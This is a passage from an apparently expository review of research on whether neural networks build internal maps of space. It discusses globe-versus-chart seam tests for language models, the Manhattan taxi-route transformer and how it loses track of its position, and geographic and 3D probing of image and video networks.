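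The effect of an edit may also depend on the prompt. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that steering along the same direction had opposite effects with an empty prompt and after a long conversation. Researchers therefore need to repeat an edit in several contexts, especially when the map, like the sphere of stars, appears only with certain prompts.

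### Moving a place across the seam

None of these experiments shows what shape the map has. Moving a city from Italy to Norway should change the answers in the same way on a flat map and a globe. To test the shape, an experiment has to move a place in a way that would give different answers on the two, such as across the 180-degree meridian or over a pole. No published study appears to have done this.

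| Edit | If the network treats the world as a globe | If it treats the world as a flat chart |
|---|---|---|
| Move Suva in Fiji 10 degrees east | Longitude changes from 178° east to about 172° west; the neighbours are Tonga, Niue and Samoa | The place is off the edge of the map; the answers stay in Fiji or stop making sense |
| Move Longyearbyen in Svalbard 3,400 km north | Latitude rises to 90° and then falls; the nearest land is northern Alaska | Latitude stops at 90° or goes past it; longitude stays at 16° east |

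One published result that bears indirectly on the question is the weak effect on longitude. Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that longitude wraps around at 180°, and on a globe no single direction is east everywhere. Suppose a network stores globe coordinates, and researchers add a vector one Earth radius long that points from the Earth's centre towards 90° east. A place on the equator at 0° moves east to 45°, but one at 140° east moves west to 115°. On a flat chart, both would move east. Averaging the results over many places can't distinguish a globe from a noisy chart, but sorting them by starting longitude could.

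Huang and colleagues' methods could not separate latitude from longitude in Llama-2-7B, and edits to either one affected the other. Separating them would be easy if the model used a flat map with one direction for each. On a globe with x, y and z coordinates, longitude depends on x and y, so giving Oslo the x and y of Singapore would also lower its latitude from 60 to about 41 degrees. But changing z alone would change latitude without affecting longitude. The result fits regional labels better than a globe, because changing a city's region changes both latitude and longitude.

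Chen and colleagues compared probes that measured error in squared degrees with probes that measured it as distance over the Earth's surface. Edits based on surface distance gave DeBERTa's country classifier an extra 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, which they took as a sign that language models represent the Earth's real geometry. But GPT-Neo's classifier gained about the same from both. The two measures also differ far from the seam at 180° longitude. In Oslo, for example, a degree of longitude is half as long as at the equator. The extra accuracy may therefore have nothing to do with whether the model's map joins east to west.

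Wurgaft and colleagues used worlds that do loop back on themselves, including the weekdays and a 9-by-9 cylinder that Llama had to infer from a long list of neighbouring words in its prompt. Distances along the surface they fitted to the activations correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's outputs, compared with 0.81 for straight-line distances. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that in Mistral 7B, "very late" on a given day lies towards the next day on the circle. But activations can form a closed loop even when the world does not. In the video of a car in a valley, the activations for the car's positions do this, although the valley has two ends.

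For a seam test to mean anything, the researchers must not build the join into the edit. Patching Apia's activation into a sentence about Suva would produce answers about Samoa whatever shape the map had, and a curve fitted through both cities would connect them by construction. Instead, researchers could take pairs of places 10 degrees of longitude apart, all far from the Pacific, and fit a rule that turns the activation for the western place into the one for the eastern place:

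h′ = Ah + b.

The rule would add the same vector b everywhere if the map were a flat chart, while A would be a rotation about the Earth's axis if the map were a globe. The researchers would not have to choose between a chart and a globe beforehand. They could then apply the rule to Suva and ask the network about the city's neighbours, time zone and distance from Honolulu.

The rule might fail only because it doesn't extend beyond the places used to fit it. Feuerstein and colleagues found that directions for dates could order dates within the period they were derived from, but not reliably outside it. A fair comparison would leave out an equally wide strip elsewhere, such as the middle of Asia, and test whether the rule works there. If it works across Asia but fails across the Pacific, the network probably has a seam.

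If an intervention worked across the Pacific, that would show that the network treats the world as round when it answers. Its internal map could still be flat, because later layers can apply the formula for a sphere to a flat map.

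## Can a network hold a good map and still get lost?

A network can contain and use an accurate map yet still give wrong answers because it loses track of its position. The best-studied example is a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. In 2024, researchers concluded from its behaviour that it had not learned the street map. In September 2026, another group found a detailed map in its activations.

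### Learning Manhattan from lists of turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the intersections where a taxi ride starts and ends, then lists the turns as compass directions such as N, NE or SW. It omits the intersections along the way, so a network has to work out where the taxi is.

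The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of routes. Two kinds were the shortest routes between pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014, one with simulated traffic and one without. The third kind was random walks, and the researchers used 91 million of them to train a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters.

All three networks did well on the usual tests. The turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100 percent of the time, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection with 91 to 99 percent accuracy.

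However, legal moves can be weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns with room for 1,000 discs each. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time because the columns are rarely full.

### Two routes to the same corner

If two taxis are at the same intersection, the same onward routes are legal for both, however they got there. The compression test checks whether a network respects this:

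1. Choose an intersection and a destination, and generate two different routes of equal length to that intersection.
2. Give the network the first route and sample 30 continuations.
3. Give it the second route and check that every turn in those continuations still has a probability above 1 percent.

The network fails the pair if even one turn falls below the threshold. The distinction test instead checks whether the network accepts different continuations when two taxis are in different situations. Both tests compare sequences of several turns because two intersections may allow the same next turn but different turns after that. The random-walk network scored 100 percent on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn, but 50 percent when they compared whole continuations.

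Vafa and colleagues also tested detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it rated least likely, while making sure the taxi could still reach its destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
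| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1 percent of the streets reduces accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. That drop matches the results for the networks trained on shortest routes, but the 1 percent is the chance of a forced turn at each step, not the share of streets closed. Their training routes without traffic average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of such rides would include a forced turn. A fall to 66 percent suggests that one detour usually made a ride fail. By contrast, the random-walk network had serious trouble only when most of its turns were forced.

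### A map with impossible streets

The researchers sampled the random-walk network's routes for 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations, then reconstructed the street map those routes implied. Whenever a route made an illegal turn, their algorithm added a false street to a nearby intersection, chosen to make as many of the following turns legal as possible. In the resulting map, some streets passed over others, and some labelled northwest ran east. Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

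The researchers tested whether a network with the right map could have produced the tangle by making occasional mistakes. They took correct routes, changed one random turn in enough of them to match the network's error rate, and ran the algorithm again. The resulting map was much cleaner.

This rules out isolated copying errors, but it doesn't rule out a network that loses track of its position. When the researchers changed one turn in a correct route, the later turns still continued from the right intersection, so the algorithm could usually connect the false street to a real neighbour. If a network loses track of its position, its later turns may fit a different part of the city, and the algorithm would draw a street leading there. A network with a correct map could therefore also produce a tangle if it tracks its position poorly.

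### The map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for a map in the random-walk network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in activation space. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method was at least 90 percent accurate for 99.6 percent of the intersections.

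The directions also contain geographic information. A linear probe fitted to 80 percent of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988 for both. In an untrained network, R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude. The untrained network probably did this well because the input includes each ride's start and destination, which are often close to the taxi. Neighbouring intersections therefore have similar average activations even without training.

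Rough coordinates are also easy to get from the input alone by starting at the ride's first intersection and adding a typical distance for each turn. The exact intersection is harder to get this way because blocks differ in length, so the 99.6 percent result is better evidence that the network learned something.

A list of locations is not yet a street map, so Beckmann and colleagues tested for streets in two ways:

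- Steering. They inserted one intersection's direction into a prompt whose other activations were averages, gave the network a turn, and looked at which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3 percent.
- Probing. For each of the eight compass directions, they fitted a linear probe to predict the next intersection from the activations on ordinary rides. At intersections they had not used for fitting, the probes were right 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent after the researchers shuffled the answers.

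A low steering score would not show that streets were missing from the network's map. In a smaller network, the correct intersection's share of top-five places fell from 59 to 32 percent late in training, while the probing score rose from 72 to 83 percent. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the steering prompt became less suitable because it gives only one earlier position and the network normally uses several.

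### Teleporting the taxi

To test whether the network uses its record of the current intersection, Beckmann and colleagues edited it. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were both one turn away from the same destination but needed different turns to get there. After the taxi arrived at X, they changed the activation at layer 11 to

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X,

where u is the direction for each intersection. If the network uses this record, it should now choose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93 percent of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit and 8 percent with the directions of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit succeeded in more than half of the trials for 94 percent of the intersections.

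Edits using a linear probe's directions succeeded in at most 59 percent of trials. This supports the idea that differences between average activations work better for editing than a probe's weights.

#### A compass for the destination

Knowing which turns are legal isn't enough to reach a distant destination. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network also represents the direction from the taxi to its destination, as an angle in a two-dimensional plane. They sorted activations into 16 groups by bearing, after removing differences due to the intersection itself. With μ_b as the average activation in group b and θ_b as its bearing, the plane's axes are

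v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b.

The angle of an activation in this plane gives the bearing to the destination with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers set this angle, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction over the next 12 turns, with the same median error.

With the plane removed, the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away on 23 percent of rides, down from 94 percent, though more than 99 percent of its turns were still legal. Removing a random plane had almost no effect.

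#### Does the network use the coordinates?

Beckmann and colleagues say they did not show that the network uses the latitude and longitude they decoded. The network could have produced the teleportation results without coordinates by storing a separate set of facts for each intersection.

The compass is indirect evidence that the network uses some kind of layout. As with the distances between Park's cities, calculating the bearing from positions would take far less storage than memorising it for each of the roughly 21 million pairs of intersections. But the network could be using something coarser than coordinates, such as neighbourhoods. A direct test would change only the latitude in the network's encoding of the taxi's position and check whether the compass turns by the right amount.

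### How the taxi gets lost

The network tracks the taxi's position by building on its earlier estimates. When the researchers erased these estimates from the activations for previous turns, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent on rides of 27 to 34 turns. When they kept only the last six estimates, accuracy was 91.7 percent.

The network makes errors because it represents the intersections in a small space. Each activation has 1,600 numbers, but 244 dimensions contain 90 percent of the variation among the directions that represent the 4,516 intersections. These directions can't all be at right angles, so an activation that represents one intersection partly matches others. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48 degrees. This overlap is called superposition, and it also made single numbers in Mistral-7B respond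 to several unrelated areas.

Let s be the strength of the signal for the correct intersection, and θ the angle between its direction and that of a wrong one. The signal for the wrong intersection is then

s cos θ + n,

where n is the contribution from everything else in the activation. The wrong intersection has the stronger signal if n is greater than s(1 − cos θ). At 48 degrees, n needs to be only about a third of s, so interference that is harmless when s is large can cause a mistake when s is small.

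The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi is still far from its destination late in a ride. This rarely happened in training, where a typical destination was nine turns from the start. Vafa and colleagues used destinations typically 32 turns away for the reconstructed map, a setup that Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. In this test, 8.5 percent of rides included an illegal turn. The taxi had made at least 60 turns and had at least 20 left at only 5.4 percent of moments in the test, but 57 percent of the illegal turns happened then. An illegal turn was more than 20 times as likely at those moments as at others.

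These error rates are enough to produce a tangled map. At 8.5 percent, about 540 of the 6,400 routes would contain an illegal turn, and each could add a false street.

Most of the network's mistakes about its position do no immediate harm. The network tends to represent intersections that have the same legal turns with similar internal directions, so if it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. It can then use earlier estimates to correct its position. Networks in Vafa and colleagues' later tests also grouped positions by legal moves, which seemed to show that they had missed the true layout. But the Manhattan network also has a precise record of individual intersections, and the grouping makes its driving more reliable.

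#### Repairing the position

Beckmann and colleagues divided the illegal turns into four main types. For each type, they removed the interference at layer 18 while keeping the signal for the correct intersection, and measured how much of the probability of an illegal turn disappeared.

| What went wrong | Share of illegal turns | Probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a partly similar direction had the strongest signal | 25% | 80% |
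| The correct intersection had the strongest signal, but others still favoured illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| An almost unrelated intersection had the strongest signal | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop appeared, along with strong interference | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal turns were unlikely ones that the network happened to sample. The same types of failure appeared in the detour test, where random edits of equal size reduced the probability of an illegal turn by at most 9 percent.

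The researchers also caused errors deliberately. When they strengthened the signal for a wrong intersection, the network sometimes chose an illegal turn, but each of these turns would have been legal at that wrong intersection. This is what one would expect if the network had the right map but the wrong location on it.

### What the detour and compression tests measured

A single forced turn did not weaken the position signal any more than a turn the network chose itself. But the least likely turn usually leads away from the destination, so a long series of forced turns leaves the taxi far from it late in the ride. When three quarters of the turns were forced, the network made an illegal turn on 25.6 percent of rides.

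The compression test fails for a similar reason. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed. In every pair, they could decode the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of both routes, so the network had represented both routes as leading to the same place. The problems began during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

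The test is very strict for long rides. A typical continuation has 85 turns, so 30 continuations have 2,550, and every turn must pass. If each turn had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, only about 8 percent of pairs would pass.

The compression score also depends on the probability threshold. Vafa and colleagues found that the random-walk network scored 0.16 with a threshold of 10 percent and 0.99 with one of 0.0001 percent. But at the lower threshold, the network accepted so many turns that its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

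Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the network treats identical situations inconsistently, but this does not show that it lacks a map. A network can also treat situations consistently without having a good map. Early in a smaller network's training, the compression score reached 0.40 when only 1.8 percent of its stress-test rides were fully legal, because the network could make the same mistakes after both routes.

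Finally, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every turn. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, the share of successful detour rides rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This removed about two thirds of the failures in the stress test, but only about a quarter in the detour test and a third in the compression test. Localisation errors are clearly a cause, but many failures remain unexplained. Because the researchers had to know where the taxi was, the experiment shows that the later layers can use a correct position, but not that the network could have found it unaided.

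### Training affects the map and the driving

In the new analysis, probes reached at least 90 percent accuracy for only 13 percent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes without simulated traffic, and 17 percent in the one trained with it. Probes for streets also did badly. Both networks had a working compass but no comparable map, so Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still fits them well.

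Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar difference in transformers trained on small grids with random place names. From the eighth of its 12 layers onward, a network trained on random walks could complete a loop even after the researchers erased its record of earlier directions. Networks trained to find shortest paths depended on that record throughout. A random walk includes wrong turns and returns to places by different routes, so knowing one's exact position is more useful.

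Longer training seems to help a network keep to valid routes after detours. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller transformer for six passes over the same random walks instead of one. With 75 percent random detours, 85 percent of its rides were valid, compared with 74 percent for the original. Another version also learned to predict its next activation from the current one and the next turn, which encourages it to keep everything it needs in the current activation, and 95 percent of its rides were valid.

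Beckmann and colleagues found that both networks had maps about as good as the original's but lost track of the current intersection less often. During the stress test, the wrong intersection had the strongest signal at 1.5 percent of steps in the original, 0.6 percent in the smaller network and 0.2 percent in the version that predicts its own activations. The effect on compression is less certain. Teoh and colleagues reported compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71 for the two smaller networks, but Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.52 and 0.56.

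Training a network to predict several turns at once is another possible remedy. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression with this method on shortest routes, while Teoh and colleagues found no such gain on random walks.

### Is the map good enough?

Whether the network has a world model depends partly on what the model is for. For intersections, the network meets Li and colleagues' requirement that it use the structure a researcher decodes from it. Vafa and colleagues set a more demanding standard. They wanted a system that could replace a mapmaker and a route planner, or help scientists discover how an unfamiliar system works.

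The random-walk network is inadequate as a route planner. An illegal turn on one ride in twelve is a serious fault even if the network's map is correct, and longer trips are an ordinary request. More training on such trips might fix this, but it's hard to rule out failures elsewhere. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for legal chess games that would lead a network to predict an illegal move. They found such games for every network they tested, although some kinds of training made the networks much more reliable.

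The case for scientific discovery is also unproven. Beckmann and colleagues found each intersection's direction by averaging the activations from visits to it, so they needed the real street map to tell where each taxi was. Someone who had only the lists of turns from an unknown city would need a different way to extract its map from the activations.

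## What do networks trained on images and video learn about space?

A photograph of a street contains information about the layout of the scene, such as how far away the walls are and where the camera stood. It also contains information about where on Earth the street is, because buildings, plants and road signs are clues to the country and sometimes the city. A network could learn to use either kind of information without the other. For example, it could recognise Lisbon by its tiles without being able to estimate how far away the buildings are.

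Ordinary photographs contain almost no evidence that the Earth is round, so even a network that judged depth perfectly could learn very little about the planet's shape from them. The horizon would be exactly at eye level on an endless flat plain, but on a globe of radius R it appears lower by about √(2h/R) radians from a camera at height h. For someone standing on a beach, that is 0.04 degrees, or about a sixth of a pixel in a picture that covers 60 degrees and is 224 pixels tall, the input size of many image networks. From an airliner at 10 km, the drop is about 3 degrees, so photographs from aircraft or from space could reveal that the world is round.

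### Where on Earth was the picture taken?

In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether image networks learn location without being trained to. They used 5,000 photographs of landmarks and 200,000 from Flickr, which they sorted by content into 40 groups such as streets, animals and food. They then fitted linear probes to the activations at every layer to predict latitude and longitude, with the same ridge regression that Gurnee and Tegmark used on Llama-2.

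Some of these networks are trained without text. Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn to fill in missing patches of a picture, and DINOv2 learns to give similar vectors to different crops of the same picture. CLIP is trained on pictures with captions, which pushes each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Larger vision-language models, such as LLaVA, pass the output of a network like CLIP to a language model.

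The networks trained with text did much better. Averaged over the landmarks and all 40 groups, R² was 0.26 for the largest DINOv2 model, 0.28 for a much smaller version of CLIP and 0.48 for a larger one. LLaVA scored 0.51, which is within the margin of error of the larger CLIP's score, so most of the geographic information was probably already in the image network. A probe with a hidden layer did no better than a linear one, so the networks trained without text probably don't contain good coordinates in a form that linear probes miss.

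#### The same pictures with and without captions

These networks learned from different pictures, which could explain the gap. Locatelli and colleagues therefore compared networks that learned from the same collection of captioned pictures, some with the captions and some without. The table gives R² for the landmarks.

| What the network learned to do | Parameters | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Match pictures to captions (MetaCLIP) | 87 million | 0.53 |
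| Match pictures to captions (MetaCLIP) | 300 million | 0.70 |
| Match pictures to captions (MetaCLIP) | 600 million | 0.73 |
| Match crops of the same picture (DINO) | 300 million | 0.26 |
| Match crops of the same picture (DINO) | 1 billion | 0.39 |
| Match crops of the same picture (DINO) | 7 billion | 0.56 |
| Fill in missing patches (MAE) | 300 million | 0.11 |
| Fill in missing patches (MAE) | 1 billion | 0.14 |

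At 300 million parameters, R² was 0.70 for networks trained with captions and at most 0.26 for those trained without. The comparison is not quite fair, because the MetaCLIP networks trained for 12.8 billion steps and the 300-million-parameter DINO network for only 2 billion. But the largest DINO network, which trained for 8 billion steps, only just beat a MetaCLIP network with one eightieth as many parameters.

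Much, but not all, of the geographic information in these networks therefore comes from words. The DINO networks were trained without captions, and their scores still rose steadily with size, presumably because building styles, vegetation and light differ from place to place.

It is less clear what the captions contribute. They often name places, so a network can learn regional labels from them, such as that the Colosseum and the Trevi Fountain both go with "Rome" although they look nothing alike. Captions may also carry word statistics that reflect where places are on a map, which would let the network learn a layout in which pictures of Rome are closer to pictures of Naples than to pictures of Oslo. Locatelli and colleagues tested their probes by ordinary cross-validation, which can't distinguish a layout from regional labels because, as with Llama-2, a probe can build a map out of country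 labels.

The networks may also have seen some of the Flickr photographs and their captions in training. Removing about 17,600 photographs whose captions named a country or gave coordinates lowered R² by at most 0.025. This excludes only the most obvious clues, since a caption that mentioned Paris but not France would have passed the filter.

A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL got the highest score on the landmarks, an R² of 0.88, when prompted to guess their coordinates. That score is weaker evidence of a map than it looks, because the probe used the activation from just before the model wrote its answer and may have picked up the coordinates it was about to print.

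Even the better networks locate pictures only roughly. The median error for Google's Gemma 3 12B was 753 km in Europe and 7,259 km in Oceania. About two thirds of the landmarks in the collection are in Europe and one percent are in Oceania, so the probe had few Pacific examples to learn from, which would also hamper a seam test. These probes predict latitude and longitude, so their scores don't show whether a network's map is flat or round.

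It is also unclear how much the difference in probe scores matters in practice. Locatelli and colleagues further trained several of the networks to identify which of 51 countries a landmark is in. The larger CLIP was right on 36 percent of about 400 test pictures and the largest DINOv2 on 32 percent, a difference of only about 16 pictures.

#### Moving a landmark

Locatelli and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B uses its location information by editing its activations. In an early activation, they replaced the numbers that mattered most to the location probe with the corresponding numbers from a picture of another landmark. They counted an edit as successful if the model still named the original landmark but put it in the other landmark's city, region or country. In one successful edit, the model placed Egypt's Step Pyramid in "Rome, Italy".

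Over 208 pairs of landmarks, the highest success rate was 11 percent, which required swapping 60 percent of the activation. Swapping the same share of randomly chosen numbers succeeded 6 percent of the time. In the best result, 78 percent of the answers gave the new location but only 12 percent still named the original landmark, so the edit had mostly replaced the representation of one picture with that of another.

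The scoring was strict, because a single misspelling in a name counted as a failure. Swapping whole numbers is also imprecise. If location is a direction spread across every number in the activation, no subset of the numbers contains only location.

### Systems that receive coordinates

Some image systems do treat the Earth as a sphere, but only because their designers built the sphere in. Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMetric*, trained a system to locate photographs by matching each picture to a vector computed from its coordinates. Part of that vector comes from 64 anchor points spread evenly over a globe. Each anchor k has a learned vector eₖ, and a place at great-circle distance dₖ from each anchor receives the weighted average

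c = Σₖ wₖeₖ, where wₖ = exp(−dₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ).

The constant τ starts at 2,000 km. Suva and Apia are closer together than that, so their distances to any anchor are similar, and their averages are similar too, whatever the anchors' vectors are. Finding that this part of the system joins the two sides of the Pacific would therefore only confirm the formula. Li and colleagues' definition of a learned world model excludes such cases.

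A system can also combine built-in and learned parts. Lin, Law and colleagues (2026), in *A 3D Isovist World Model*, trained a network on simulated walks through Manhattan and Paris. At each step, the network received the distance to the nearest surface in every direction, along with the walker's movement, and predicted the distances at the next step. It stored past observations in a grid indexed by world coordinates, so the grid's layout was built in rather than learned. The network received no city labels, but a linear probe on its activations identified the city with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for a probe on the raw distances. The network learned features that distinguish the two cities' streets, which is much less than learning a map.

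Lin and colleagues contrast their grid with a network that Gornet and Thomson described in 2024. That network was trained only to predict the next view in a small, Minecraft-style world, but its activations still revealed the viewer's position.

### Three-dimensional scenes from flat video

A network can predict the next frame of a video better if it represents depth. When the camera moves sideways by a distance v, a point at depth Z shifts across the picture by fv/Z, where f is the focal length, so near things shift more than distant ones.

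In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in four video generators (WAN2.1-14B, Open-Sora 2.0, CogVideoX and Aether) and in V-JEPA, a video network that does not generate pictures. For comparison, they also tested DINOv2 and Fast3R. DINOv2 processed each frame separately, so its activations contain nothing about how the frames fit together. Fast3R was trained on three-dimensional data to reconstruct scenes.

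The researchers got activations from a generator by adding noise to a real video, running one step of noise removal and recording a middle layer. They kept the video networks' weights fixed and trained a probe, a small transformer with four blocks, on the activations for four frames. The probe predicted the depth of every pixel, the position of every visible point in one shared coordinate system, and the camera's position and orientation.

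The table shows results for the shared points and the camera. Point errors are on a relative scale, and lower is better. The camera score is the share of frame pairs for which the predicted rotation and direction of movement are both within a tolerance, averaged over tolerances from 0 to 30 degrees. A perfect score is 1.

| Network | Single objects: point error | Single objects: camera score | Large scenes: point error | Large scenes: camera score |
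|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.56 | 0.51 | 2.81 | 0.25 |
| V-JEPA | 0.44 | 0.62 | 1.58 | 0.56 |
| CogVideoX | 0.49 | 0.57 | 1.75 | 0.49 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast3R, trained for 3D | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 0.64 |

WAN did nearly as well as Fast3R on videos of single objects and better on large, cluttered scenes. This may be because Fast3R had trained on the object videos but not on the scenes.

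A probe this powerful can do some of the geometry itself. The DINOv2 row shows how much, because DINOv2 processes each frame separately. The probe still reached a camera score of 0.51 on single objects, so the difference between DINOv2 and WAN is better evidence of what WAN learned than WAN's score alone. DINOv2 did about as well as V-JEPA and CogVideoX on depth, which concerns one frame at a time, but worse on points and cameras, which have to be consistent across all the frames.

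The reference answers came from VGGT, another neural network, so the errors measure disagreement with VGGT rather than with physical measurements. Larger models were not consistently more accurate. WAN's point error was 23 percent lower with 14 billion parameters than with 1.3 billion, but the larger model also had extra training data. CogVideoX did slightly worse with 5 billion parameters than with 2 billion. Aether, a version of CogVideoX with further 3D training, did better than the original on large scenes and slightly worse on single objects.

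Networks that process single pictures also contain some information about geometry. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry? (2026)* reports that probes predicted the camera's focal length with an R² of 0.81 to 0.94 and the rotation of objects with an R² of about 0.70. It also shows that a low score can be misleading. For the sideways tilt of a person's head, the R² for DINOv2 rose from 0.05 to 0.78 when the probe could concentrate on the patches showing the face. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, 2026) compared 31 image networks and found that objects in similar poses tend to have similar activations, but much more so in some networks than in others.

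### Do activations move as the camera moves?

A probe can recover a camera's position even if distances between activations don't match distances in the room. *SeeSE3* (Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether movements between activations match the camera's movements. The question comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who held that a being that never moved could not have acquired the concept of space. Image networks are a good test of this idea because they never choose where the camera goes.

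For each room, the researchers looked for a single matrix W that turns the change in activation z between two frames into the camera's movement ΔP, which has three numbers for position and three for rotation:

ΔP ≈ W(z₂ − z₁).

None of the networks passed. R² was −0.28 for DINOv2 and 0.09 for V-JEPA, the best in the comparison.

No network could pass this test perfectly if the camera turns full circle. After four quarter turns, the camera faces its original direction and the activation returns to its starting value, so the four changes in activation add up to zero. But W would have to map each change to 90 degrees, for a total of 360 degrees instead of zero. Longitude has the same problem where it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees.

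The results improved when the researchers first passed each frame's activation through a small neural network trained for the purpose. For DINOv2, R² rose to about 0.65 in three rooms. The method still did badly in most rooms. R² was positive in about a third of 707 rooms in one dataset and above 0.3 in only 3 to 6 percent, depending on the network.

In the best scene of another dataset, V-JEPA reached an R² of 0.80 even when the two frames had almost no visible surface in common, so where the method worked, it was not simply matching the same objects in two pictures. Rotations were easier to recover than movements. The shift fv/Z stays the same if the camera's movement v and the depth Z both double, so a camera that moves two metres in a large room can record the same pictures as one that moves one metre in a half-size copy. To tell the two apart, a network must have learned how big furniture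 usually is.

Chen and colleagues call the networks' features "natively curved". The curvature is in the activations, while the rooms themselves have ordinary flat-space geometry.

### A test that flat cues can't pass

A probe may be able to predict camera direction without any three-dimensional information. For example, if the left-hand ball in a picture looks bigger, the camera is probably nearer to it, and the shadows give further clues. Testing the probe on new pictures won't expose this shortcut if they were taken from the same camera positions as the training pictures.

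Ding (2026, *Beyond the Training Cameras*) designed an experiment to expose it. Each of 48 computer-generated scenes shows a red ball and a blue ball of equal size on a chequered floor. As the camera moves around them, the software adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep the centres of the balls at the same two pixels. Only the balls' apparent size, the shading, the shadows and the view of the floor change.

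Ding ran the pictures through eight networks: four image generators, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP, which resembles CLIP. Let α be the viewing direction relative to the pair of balls, and let a and b be the activations for the two balls, minus their averages over the camera's path. Ding fitted

a − b ≈ W (cos α, sin α)

with the same matrix W for every scene. The two columns of W are directions in activation space that span a plane, and the predicted difference between the balls traces a closed curve in that plane as the camera goes round. On new scenes, R² ranged from 0.41 for SigLIP to 0.87 for the generator Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). In another generator, PixArt-α, it was 0.71 for the difference but only 0.05 for either ball alone.

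A cosine and sine pair places directions of 359 and 1 degrees close together. Ding warns that finding a plane with this pair is weak evidence by itself. Any activation that varies smoothly as the camera circles a scene will contain these slow waves, as word embeddings of the months do. The same pair of activation directions works for all the scenes, which is stronger evidence.

To measure the shortcut, Ding trained a comparison decoder, a small neural network that received only measurements of the balls' outlines and shadows. Ding fitted this decoder and linear readouts from the eight networks to pictures from cameras on circular paths. The test cameras followed ellipses, which took them partly outside the range of positions used for fitting. The table gives the average error in degrees. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

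| Source of the prediction | Cameras within the fitted range | Cameras well outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the networks | 2–5 | 6–8 |
| SD3 | 6.5 | 22 |
| Outline and shadow measurements | 2.4 | 63 |

The measurements did as well as the networks within the fitted range but failed outside it, where seven of the readouts stayed accurate. An ordinary probing test, which stays within the fitted range, could not have shown whether the networks represented viewing direction or only a few flat cues. Barenholtz ran a similar test on Llama-2, leaving out whole continents when fitting the probes, and the probes failed.

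The result doesn't rule out every two-dimensional cue. Ding's rival decoder had no measurements of the floor pattern, and a decoder that used them might have done better at new positions. The networks may also have seen similar views during their original training, so only the readouts were known to be extrapolating.

The result is also weaker for other objects. With cylinders, the error outside the range was 68 degrees for PixArt-α and 55 for DINOv2. The appearance of a cylinder's top changes with the camera's height, and all the cameras outside the range were at unfamiliar heights. With scans of real household objects, no network had a plane that worked for all scenes. Errors outside the range ran from 14 degrees for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 108 for SD3, compared with 42 for the outline and shadow measurements.

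#### Trying to turn the camera from inside

Ding also tested whether PixArt-α uses the plane. When it was removed at the network's seventh block, the error in the viewing direction decoded from the next block rose from 7 to 37 degrees. Removing six other directions that together carried at least as much variation raised the error only to 9 degrees. Much of the information about viewing direction in later blocks therefore passes through the plane, although the error fell back to 13 degrees by the last block.

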